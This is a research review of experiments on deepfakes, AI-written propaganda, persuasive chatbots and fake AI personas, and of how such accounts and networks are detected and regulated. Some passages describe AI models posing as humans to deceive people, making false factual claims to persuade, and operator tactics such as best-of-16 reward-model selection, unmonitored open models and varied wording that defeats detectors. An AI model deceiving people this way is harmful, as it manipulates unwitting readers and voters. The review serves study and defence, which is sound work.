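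In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with much larger groups and more background information. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 British participants, who read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a video of an AI-generated woman telling a podcast that she had recognised the driver as a local politician. The politician never appears, so the deception is a realistic video of a fake persona rather than a forged recording of a public figure. Again, the warning reduced the video's influence on guilt ratings but did not remove it.

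In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Her supposed reputation affected the guilt ratings more than the warning did. Even the bad reputation and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect. An operator who invents a witness may therefore gain as much from giving her a good reputation as from making her face look real.

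Deepfakes can also reduce support for real politicians, at least briefly. For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) questioned people in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* reports that support for the targeted politicians fell even though viewers doubted the clips, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the week.

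Deepfakes can also show events instead of speeches. *False failures, real distrust* tested a deepfake video of an infrastructure failure on about 300 people each in the United States and Singapore. The video raised Americans' distrust of their government by 0.24 standard deviations but had no detectable effect in Singapore. This may be because a fake works better where people already half expect what it shows, but the experiment can't confirm that.

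### Whether better realism has raised the effect

Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, in September 2024, replaced the face swap with a fully AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Among viewers who received no warning, 87.5% believed the confession and cited the video as their reason, compared with 83% of those who watched a real actress read the same script. The older face swap had convinced 86.5%, against 90% for the real recording. Both fakes convinced about as many viewers as real footage did, so the newer technology had almost no room to improve on the older one.

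Wittenberg and colleagues tested 72 real video clips and found that they shifted attitudes only about a tenth of a standard deviation more than their transcripts did. A perfect deepfake would look exactly like a real recording, so greater realism is unlikely to raise video's average advantage over text far beyond that unless the message itself changes.

Improving a poor fake can make more difference than improving a good one. In Murphy's experiment, going from homemade to paid fakes raised the share of false memories from 14% to 25%, but did not consistently increase lost votes. Better tools also let people without special skills make fakes as good as those that already worked in 2023.

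Video may add more persuasive power over text when it shows an event than when it shows someone talking. Most of these experiments used clips of speakers, and a transcript preserves nearly everything a speaker says. Text is a much poorer substitute for footage of a burning building. The newest video generators make such scenes cheap to produce, but Clark and Lewandowsky, as well as Spearing and colleagues, tested only synthetic speakers.

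Scandalous deepfakes can be easier to spot than dull ones. When Barari and colleagues asked participants to pick out fakes, 21% spotted one in which Hillary Clinton criticises an opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which Trump resigns before the election. An operator therefore has to weigh how believable a clip is against how much it would matter if viewers believed it. However, several experiments found that clips damaged politicians even when viewers did not find them credible.

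### The liar's dividend

For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to measure how much a politician gains by calling a true scandal fake. They showed participants real scandals and varied the politician's response. In one kind of denial, the politician suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more. In another, the politician tried to rally supporters by blaming opponents for the story.

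Williamson reports in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, a summary of the research, that politicians who falsely cried fake news kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, among voters of different parties. According to *Cry fake news and gain support*, fact-checking could eliminate this gain in another of the experiments.

The denial was much less successful when participants saw the scandal on video. At the time of these experiments, most of the liar's dividend therefore came from denying written reports, which politicians could do long before deepfakes existed. The experiments took place before realistic fake video became cheap, so recordings could still become easier to dismiss, as Giles and colleagues predicted.

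The table above gives some signs of how this might happen. The guilt rating was 1.29 instead of 2.18 when viewers saw a false warning that the real recording was a deepfake. A mere reminder that deepfakes exist lowered it to 1.49. The third experiment found a smaller drop, from 2.00 to 1.56, which could be due to chance. The warnings seemed to come from a social media platform, and viewers would probably be more sceptical if they came from the accused person.

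Party loyalty also affects whether people believe real videos. Barari and colleagues showed participants genuine footage of Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president. Half of Republicans accepted it as authentic, but only 20% of Democrats did. Franziska Marquart of the University of Copenhagen worked on an experiment in which 788 people completed two rounds of questions about an authentic political video. Calling the video misinformation or disinformation lowered its credibility for at least three days but did not measurably change participants' policy preferences. Since attitudes again did not follow belief, a politician who discredits a recording may not win back every voter who left because of it.

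### From "no more persuasive" to "no more dangerous"

In the Warren experiment, Barari and colleagues compared people who had all received the false story. They could not measure how many people each version would have reached on a real platform, where users scroll past most of what they see, so they could not rule out that deepfakes are more dangerous than written lies. Wittenberg took up part of this question in her later doctoral work, which explored whether video's advantage lies in capturing and holding attention, according to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*.

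Sharing matters even more, because it compounds. Participants in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues were 0.08 SD more willing to share a video than its transcript. That sounds trivial, but suppose that each viewer brings in r new viewers on average, with r below 1. A post that starts with n viewers then reaches

n / (1 − r)

people in total. With 1,000 initial viewers, the audience is 5,000 if r is 0.8 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they show how a one-eighth increase in sharing could double an audience. Stated willingness to share is also an imperfect guide to what people do, and no survey can reproduce the news coverage that a sensational video might attract.

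Most of these researchers questioned participants within minutes of showing them the video. When they followed participants for a week, the effects were weaker or participants could usually identify the fake. These later results are reassuring about a deepfake released months before a vote, but not about the last-minute fake that the two law professors feared.

The choice of target can make deepfakes look more or less persuasive. Most Americans already had an opinion of Obama, which one clip could hardly change, while nobody had an opinion of John Carter, so one clip could determine what people thought of him. A town council candidate falls between them, because voters may know little more than the candidate's name but can ask a neighbour or read a denial. None of these experiments used such a target, although cheap deepfakes may do the most damage in such cases.

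Repetition probably favours fake personas. Hedrih points out that participants in Murphy's study saw only one or two fakes, whereas real disinformation often recurs on several platforms and seems to come from different people. A persona network can provide that repetition at little extra cost. These experiments used a single false story as the text, so similar results for video and text don't show how a deepfake would compare with hundreds of invented people making the same claim.

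## Experiments on AI-written text, conversation and apparent consensus

To persuade people, an operator can have a fake persona post a message or argue with a real person, or have several personas express the same view so that it looks common. Researchers have tested each method in randomized experiments, as they did with deepfakes, but usually with unsigned articles or openly identified chatbots instead of full personas.

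### Messages

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 experiment comparing real propaganda with articles by GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The team took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three new versions. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the main claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Each person read articles on two of the six topics, and their answers on the other four served as a control.

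| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unedited | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts that a fluent English speaker had improved | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from the improved prompts | 52.7% |

The last row overstates GPT-3's performance because the researchers chose the best articles after seeing how readers responded. An operator would have to test the articles on readers first to do the same. Still, 16 of the 18 unedited articles made the intended point. Musser estimated that a model saves a propagandist money once about 25% of its drafts are usable, so even GPT-3 was probably well above that threshold.

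Gains of around 20 percentage points partly reflect the choice of claims, because most readers probably had no opinion about Saudi Arabia and the border wall. Later studies tested AI-written messages on more familiar questions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 4,829 people, in which such messages changed attitudes even on polarised policies like a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted readers' agreement with a political statement by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

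### Conversation

Those larger experiments mainly tested conversation. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Across conditions, the chats moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such chat.

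GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through its written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more so. Wittenberg and colleagues found that videos were roughly twice as persuasive as their transcripts. A transcript is a weaker baseline than a message written to persuade, so we can't use these ratios to rank the two improvements. But an operator might gain about as much by conversing with people as by switching from text to video.

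Other researchers found no clear benefit from conversation. In Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), neither interactive messages nor personally tailored ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports similar opinion shifts from live and static formats. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a benefit of only 3 to 4 points, which is easy to miss without a very large sample.

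In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The effects were about three times as large among 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their 2025 elections. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

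As with deepfakes, familiar targets seem harder to shift. Americans had heard about Trump for years, while probably few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. Even the American effect was large for politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

### What makes a model more persuasive

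Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring an AI's arguments to each person did much less to make them persuasive than other changes did, though people often worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. They tried three ways of tailoring, including training a model on details such as participants' age, ideology and party.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 |
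| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Adding a reward model to an open model | 2.3 |
| Using a newer GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers trained the reward model, a separate model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open version of Llama, Meta's language model, from about 6 points to 9, enough to match the older GPT-4o. An operator could therefore get a strongly persuasive chatbot without using a model that an AI company monitors.

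These changes worked largely by making the model state more facts, or things that sounded like facts. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Instructing models to tell stories, appeal to moral values or listen sympathetically was less effective. When Lin and colleagues stopped their chatbots from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

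Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue with information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them wrong.

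The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. David Rand, a senior author of both Hackenburg's and Lin's papers, told Scientific American that a model that runs out of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws". In all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

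### Tests against human experts

Newer models have outperformed human persuaders. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In the first of their two experiments, chatbots raised the share who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. A chat takes longer, so the extra time may explain part of the difference. Asking the models for facts did not always make them more persuasive, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

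*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which human persuaders used the same chat window as the AI and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and later practised against the AI that had beaten them. All effects below are relative to a chat about a non-political subject.

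| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

The AI also raised more money than the canvassers in a separate experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased it by about 7 pence.

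The result for the limited AI is the most relevant to fake personas. Without limits, the AI answered in less than a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a similar pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer beat the coached debaters. Participants also found it more humanlike. An operator whose persona must pass as human in a live chat therefore loses most of the AI's advantage over human experts, though the AI still matches a champion debater for pennies. On a forum, where people expect long replies and wait hours for them, the operator may keep more of that advantage.

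Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with how often the partner was wrong. Unlike a forged video of a speech, a conversation contains dozens of small claims, and few people will check them all.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained about a month after participants chatted with GPT-4o. Roughly a third remained among the American voters in Lin's study. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

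These follow-ups are much longer than the one-week studies of political deepfakes, so we can't compare how quickly the two kinds of effect fade. But the follow-ups suggest that a single conversation months before an election would have little influence on the result. An operator would have to return to the same people to keep the effect, which is easier with a persona they know than with a video they have already seen.

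### Posing as a human

Pretending to be human doesn't seem to make a chatbot's argument more convincing. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot introduce itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a human. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.00 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and by 0.02 points five weeks later. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* found similar effects from human and bot partners.

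Disguising an AI as a person does protect the operator from warnings about AI, because nobody can give one about an account that everyone takes for a person. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling people beforehand that the model was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the chat also reduces persuasion.

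### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A University of Zurich team came closest to testing AI personas under real conditions. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, without telling the people involved. On the forum, which has almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

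*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft summary, describes the procedure. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner, and the account posted it after a delay of around 15 minutes. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three types of reply. A generic reply used only the post itself. A personalised one also used the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their posting history. The third type came from a model the team had trained on comments that had won deltas.

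Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%. Human comments won one about 3% of the time, so the team described its AI as three to six times as persuasive as people.

Much of the anger concerned the personas. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Reddit users had not agreed to take part, although the team told the models that they had, according to iAfrica. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The university first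 defended approving the study but confirmed that the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It later said that the results would not be published and its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly.

Ethics aside, the headline comparison is weak evidence that AI personas persuade better than people. The team randomised posts among its three kinds of AI reply, but not between AI and humans. It skipped posts that required recent knowledge and sent only the best of 16 drafts, while the human average included quick objections.

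The team also dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left only 478 of the original 1,061. If people who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, dropping those posts would have inflated the success rate. The Decoder reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%, although some of those comments may have been follow-ups in the same discussion. The people who award deltas have asked for counterarguments, and a delta can mark a small concession. The team did not measure anyone's opinion before and after reading the replies.

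The comparison among the AI replies is more reliable because the team randomised it. Personalised replies did not do meaningfully better than generic ones, which is consistent with the small benefit of tailoring in the British experiments. The team also reported that no forum user raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. If so, AI personas can take part in a demanding debate forum for months without anyone openly suspecting them.

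### Making a view look common

One persona can deliver a message or an argument, but a false consensus requires several. Psychologists distinguish two reasons people follow a majority: they want to fit in (normative influence), and they assume that many people are unlikely to be wrong (informational influence). Ten accounts run by one language model provide no more information than one account, but a reader who takes them for ten people cannot know this.

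Solomon Asch's experiments, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), are the classic test of how many people it takes to sway someone. Participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length after hearing actors give the same wrong answer. A single actor hardly influenced them. With two actors, participants gave the wrong answer 13.6% of the time, and with three, 31.8%. Adding more actors made little difference. When one other person in the room gave the correct answer, participants gave the wrong answer only about a quarter as often.

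AI agents seem to produce a similar plateau. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five agents, which presented the same arguments regardless of how many there were. Three agents changed opinions more than one did, but five were no more effective than three. In the group with five, more participants rejected the arguments and moved further away from the agents' position. When several agents agreed with participants, they made the participants' existing views more extreme. With only about 31 people in each group, the experiment can't show exactly where the effect levels off.

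Likes and votes can also create an impression of consensus without any argument. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some new comments on a news-sharing site a single positive vote. Those comments ended up rated about 25% higher on average than comments left alone. A single negative vote had no lasting effect because other users corrected it. An operator may therefore get real users to add likes by buying a few early ones, which cost a fraction of a cent each at the prices the NATO researchers in Riga paid. A higher rating helps people see a comment but isn't evidence that they believe it.

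Some social signals have no such effect. Starting in April 2025, Oda, Makovi and colleagues studied 2,442 Reddit posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users (*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, 2026). They gave most of these users a public award worth about a dollar. The award came from either an account that looked human or an obvious bot, with a message that either praised the user or said they had won a lottery. Recipients often wrote back, especially to the "human" account, but they did not post more than users who received nothing. The bot's lottery awards may have made people post less, but the researchers made many comparisons, so this could be a chance result. The experiment tested praise from one stranger rather than apparent agreement among many, so it mainly shows that a fake account can get people to reply more easily than it can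 change how much they post.

*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) found that people judged an opinion to be more widespread when one group member repeated it, even when they knew that every statement had come from the same person. Repetition also makes factual claims seem more likely to be true. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw trivia statements up to 27 times. The second exposure raised belief the most, and each later one added less.

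If these results carry over to social media, an operator gains little by sending hundreds of personas into one discussion. The first three voices or the first few repetitions produce most of the effect, and a bigger crowd may put readers off or attract the platform's attention. A large network is more useful for covering many discussions. In groups of three, 1,000 personas could create a small false majority in 333 places at once. However, Asch's results with a lone ally suggest that one real user who disagrees may undo much of the effect.

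### Getting people to listen

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to read a message or talk to a chatbot, and participants usually knew they were dealing with an AI. In Lin's experiments, they also knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). By contrast, a fake account has to compete for attention with everything else on the screen. The most persuasive conversations in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues typically lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people will spend arguing with a stranger.

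Chen, Kalla and colleagues put a price on this problem in 2025. They divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, which correspond to reach and the persuasion effect in the formula for cost per changed mind. They spent $199.74 on Facebook-style adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including 5 cents for running the model, each one cost $3.68. In their experiments, a conversation still raised support by about 5 percentage points a month later, so

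$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter.

Offering people a dollar to chat lowered the cost to $53, and recruiting them from a survey company lowered it to $48. The team estimated $100 for ordinary video adverts. Scale was the bigger obstacle, because less than 1% of the people who saw the dollar offer (73 of 8,253) sent the chatbot two or more messages.

Even the chatbots' cost advantage depends on a generous assumption. The team assumed that chatbots would keep the full effect measured in the experiments but that adverts would keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest figure any of 12 experts suggested. The median expert suggested 14%, which would lower the cost of adverts to about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to chatbots would raise their cost to about $525.

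One reply to this objection is that an operator with fake personas doesn't have to invite people to a chat, because the personas can join arguments that people are already having, as the Zurich accounts did. Bystanders may also read an exchange in a public thread, and the experiments don't count them. Payment doesn't fully explain why participants kept talking, since the British participants in 2025 could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but continued for seven on average. Knowing that they faced an AI probably didn't make participants easier to persuade either, judging by the test of a chatbot posing as human.

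Fake accounts have also changed how people behave outside the laboratory. In an experiment published in 2017 and described in the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), Kevin Munger used bots to reply to people who had posted racist tweets. Whether those people posted fewer racist tweets afterwards depended on the bot's profile, and the reply worked when the bot appeared to be a white man with many followers. However, a personal rebuke about something you have just written is hard to ignore, and a persona posting about tax policy in a long comment thread may not get as much attention.

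## Detecting and removing each tactic

A fake is useful to an operator only until someone exposes it, and investigators expose deepfakes and fake personas in different ways. A deepfake shows a specific event, so anyone who knows what really happened can refute it. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* recounts how an AI-generated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media in May 2023 and caused a brief dip in the US stock market. People near the building could refute it without forensic software because they could see that nothing had exploded.

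Investigators can expose some personas by checking the details they claim. The Katie Jones profile named an employer and a university, and neither could find any trace of her. But an account that claims only to belong to a nurse in Ohio offers very little to check, and the opinions it posts can't be fake in the way a photograph can, so investigators have to judge it by its behaviour. To find a network, they look for accounts that seem independent but act together.

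### Telling fake video from real

Examining the video itself matters most when nobody can check whether the event happened, as with a supposed secret recording of a private meeting. Most people are poor at this. In 2024 CSIS, the think tank that Katie Jones claimed to work for, reported on a test in which nearly 1,300 North Americans judged whether images, audio and video were real. They were right 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Accuracy ranged from 49% for images to 55% for video with sound, and was lower for clips in a foreign language. Only 10.7% of participants recognised the most convincing synthetic image as fake.

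In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer video. They took 271 real clips of a person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and used seven recent generators to make 2,420 fakes of similar scenes. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. They identified 52.6% of these fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, which are mostly face swaps and animated faces.

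The volunteers flagged 52.6% of the fake clips as fake, along with 24% of the real ones. Someone guessing would flag both kinds equally often. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, the volunteers would be right about 64% of the time, which is somewhat better than Shykula and colleagues suggest when they describe 52.6% as barely above chance. The volunteers did no better than guessing against one generator, LTX 2.3, a model anyone can download, when it started from the first frame of a real video. They flagged 25.2% of those fakes, about the same share as for real footage.

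Participants in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) caught about 71% of fakes, and almost everything they flagged was fake. But these results come from averaging the ratings for each video, so one person's mistake could cancel out another's. They are probably closer to a crowd's performance than to that of one person scrolling through a feed.

Detection software also has trouble with new generators. Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The best of the nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested reached 69.7%. Another scored 94.3% on an older collection but 49.8% in their test. *SynthForensics* (2026) reports similar results for other synthetic videos of people, with detectors averaging roughly 54% to 73%.

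Such a detector would be nearly useless for screening everything people upload. When set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, the best one misclassifies 35.9% of fakes and 35.9% of real videos. If 100 of 10,000 videos were fake, it would catch about 64 of them and wrongly flag about 3,550 real ones.

Much of this failure comes from outdated training data, since all nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on fakes from a single newer generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUROC on videos from Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%, even though its training data included no Veo videos. It did not improve on videos from Kling 3.0, and training on LTX 2.3 instead made the detector slightly worse overall. Retraining can therefore help detectors catch up with new generators, but the gains are uneven and the retraining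 has to be repeated.

### Recognising an AI-run account

With text, researchers usually test whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work online in groups of three without telling them that some teammates were AI agents. Afterwards, participants judged 31.7% of the AI teammates to be AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who knew more about AI did no better.

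People do better when they are looking for an AI. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), participants asked to identify the humans in a group chat were right 64% to 74% of the time, depending on the language model. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people failed to pick out the human conversation from Reddit-style discussions in 39% of cases. Practice may also help. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students improved as they played a game in which AI agents impersonated them and their classmates. But they could use what they knew about each other, which a stranger reading a comment thread can't do.

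The results of Yan and colleagues are probably closest to everyday conditions, because most people on social media are not trying to spot fakes. They also fit the Zurich experiment, in which no forum user openly suspected the AI accounts.

Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on participants' wording and response times, and it identified the AI in 95% of the groups with two humans and one AI. But it was trained on other conversations with the same agents on the same tasks, so it would probably do worse on accounts run by an unfamiliar operator.

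Even a perfect AI detector would not identify fake personas. People wrote the posts for the Internet Research Agency's fake American activists, and many real people post AI-written text.

### The fox8 network

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter, now X, for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Bots sometimes posted these refusals by accident. The search found 9,112 accounts, but when they checked 100 of them by hand, they judged that 76 belonged to real people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

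Some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three websites. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of them and named the group the fox8 network after one of the sites.

Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. They mixed original posts with replies and reposts, and shared selfies the operator had copied from other websites. Botometer, which scores accounts on more than 1,000 features, classified almost none of them as bots. A classifier from OpenAI separated them fairly well from a sample of human accounts, but it also labelled 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts as bots. Yang and Menczer examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious.

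The pattern was much clearer across the fox8 accounts as a group. The average account had about 14 followers inside the network, and this number varied far less than it does among real users. Any two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group. The three websites shared an IP address and were registered within two days of each other.

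The shared links are weaker evidence than these patterns, because Yang and Menczer selected the accounts for having those links. The network also mainly promoted cryptocurrency, so it was not a typical influence operation. They found it only because its operator was careless, so we can't infer from this discovery how many such networks more careful operators might be running.

### How coordination detection works

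A coordination detector compares every pair of accounts and counts how often they do the same unusual thing, such as posting the same link within an hour. It then looks for groups with many strong connections. Raw counts are misleading, because two busy news outlets will often post similar stories. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, therefore adjust for volume:

strength of connection = matching posts ÷ √(posts by A × posts by B)

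Suppose two news channels publish 2,000 posts each and share 40 matching posts. Their connection score is 40 ÷ 2,000, or 0.02. Two small accounts with 100 posts each and 20 matches score 0.2, ten times higher, despite having half as many matches.

A high score doesn't prove deception. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that coordinated patterns can also emerge without manipulation. For example, fans of a band may all post the same hashtag on the day of a release. An investigator still has to show that the accounts are lying about who runs them.

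Language models weaken detection based on matching text because they make it easy for every account to write something different. To measure this, Antonakaki and Ioannidis inserted invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels into real posts from 195 public Telegram channels, collected during the 2025 conflicts in Gaza and Iran. A detector that looks for identical text found copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly, but its AUROC fell to between 36% and 53% (50% is chance) when each channel used its own wording. Detectors based on links or timing also worked only on campaigns whose channels shared links or coordinated when they posted.

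Comparing the meanings of posts worked better. Software can convert each post into a list of numbers so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even when one is in English and the other in Russian. This method found every campaign that posted its message often, with an AUROC of 100%. It was much less useful against quiet campaigns. An analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign.

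Making the detector more sensitive also makes it flag more real channels. For the campaign that was hardest to detect, a setting that caught 80% of the invented channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. It flagged about 30% of the channels with an alternative view of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were very small, but a platform that removed accounts on this basis could silence one political side more than another.

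Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which AI agents wrote even the ordinary posts. Every detector failed there, because the ordinary channels' posts were so similar that their coordination scores were about 40 times those of real channels. If real users let AI write more of their posts, fake networks may become harder to detect for the same reason.

These tests used only public messages. A platform can also see where accounts log in from and how they signed up, which rewording a post doesn't change. Anton Dek of the Cambridge team told the University of Cambridge that some platforms ban IP addresses after failed registrations.

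Profile pictures can also connect accounts whose posts differ. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* describes a network promoting the president of the COP28 climate summit, in which several accounts had portraits of women posed the same way in front of landmarks. In another network, separate accounts used slightly different pictures of the same invented man. Some image tools produce pictures in sets of four, so three lookalikes may point to an undiscovered fourth account. Newer image models make fewer telltale errors, such as lopsided glasses, but their more realistic portraits can still resemble others in the same network.

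### Labels, marks and SIM cards

Governments and platforms have introduced several remedies, most of which affect one tactic much more than the other.

| Remedy | What it affects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible labels on deepfakes | Deepfakes | EU duty since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks in AI output | Deepfakes, and AI-made content that personas post | EU duty since 2 August 2026, or 2 December for generators already on the market |
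| Chatbots and AI agents that identify themselves | AI-run personas | EU duty since 2 August 2026 |
| Country-of-origin labels on accounts | Personas that claim a false location | In use on X |
| Ban on SIM farms | Personas of any kind | In force in the United Kingdom |

The EU duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026). The later deadline for existing generators to mark their output, described in Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), passed only days ago. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for companies to mark and label content, and a set of official icons.

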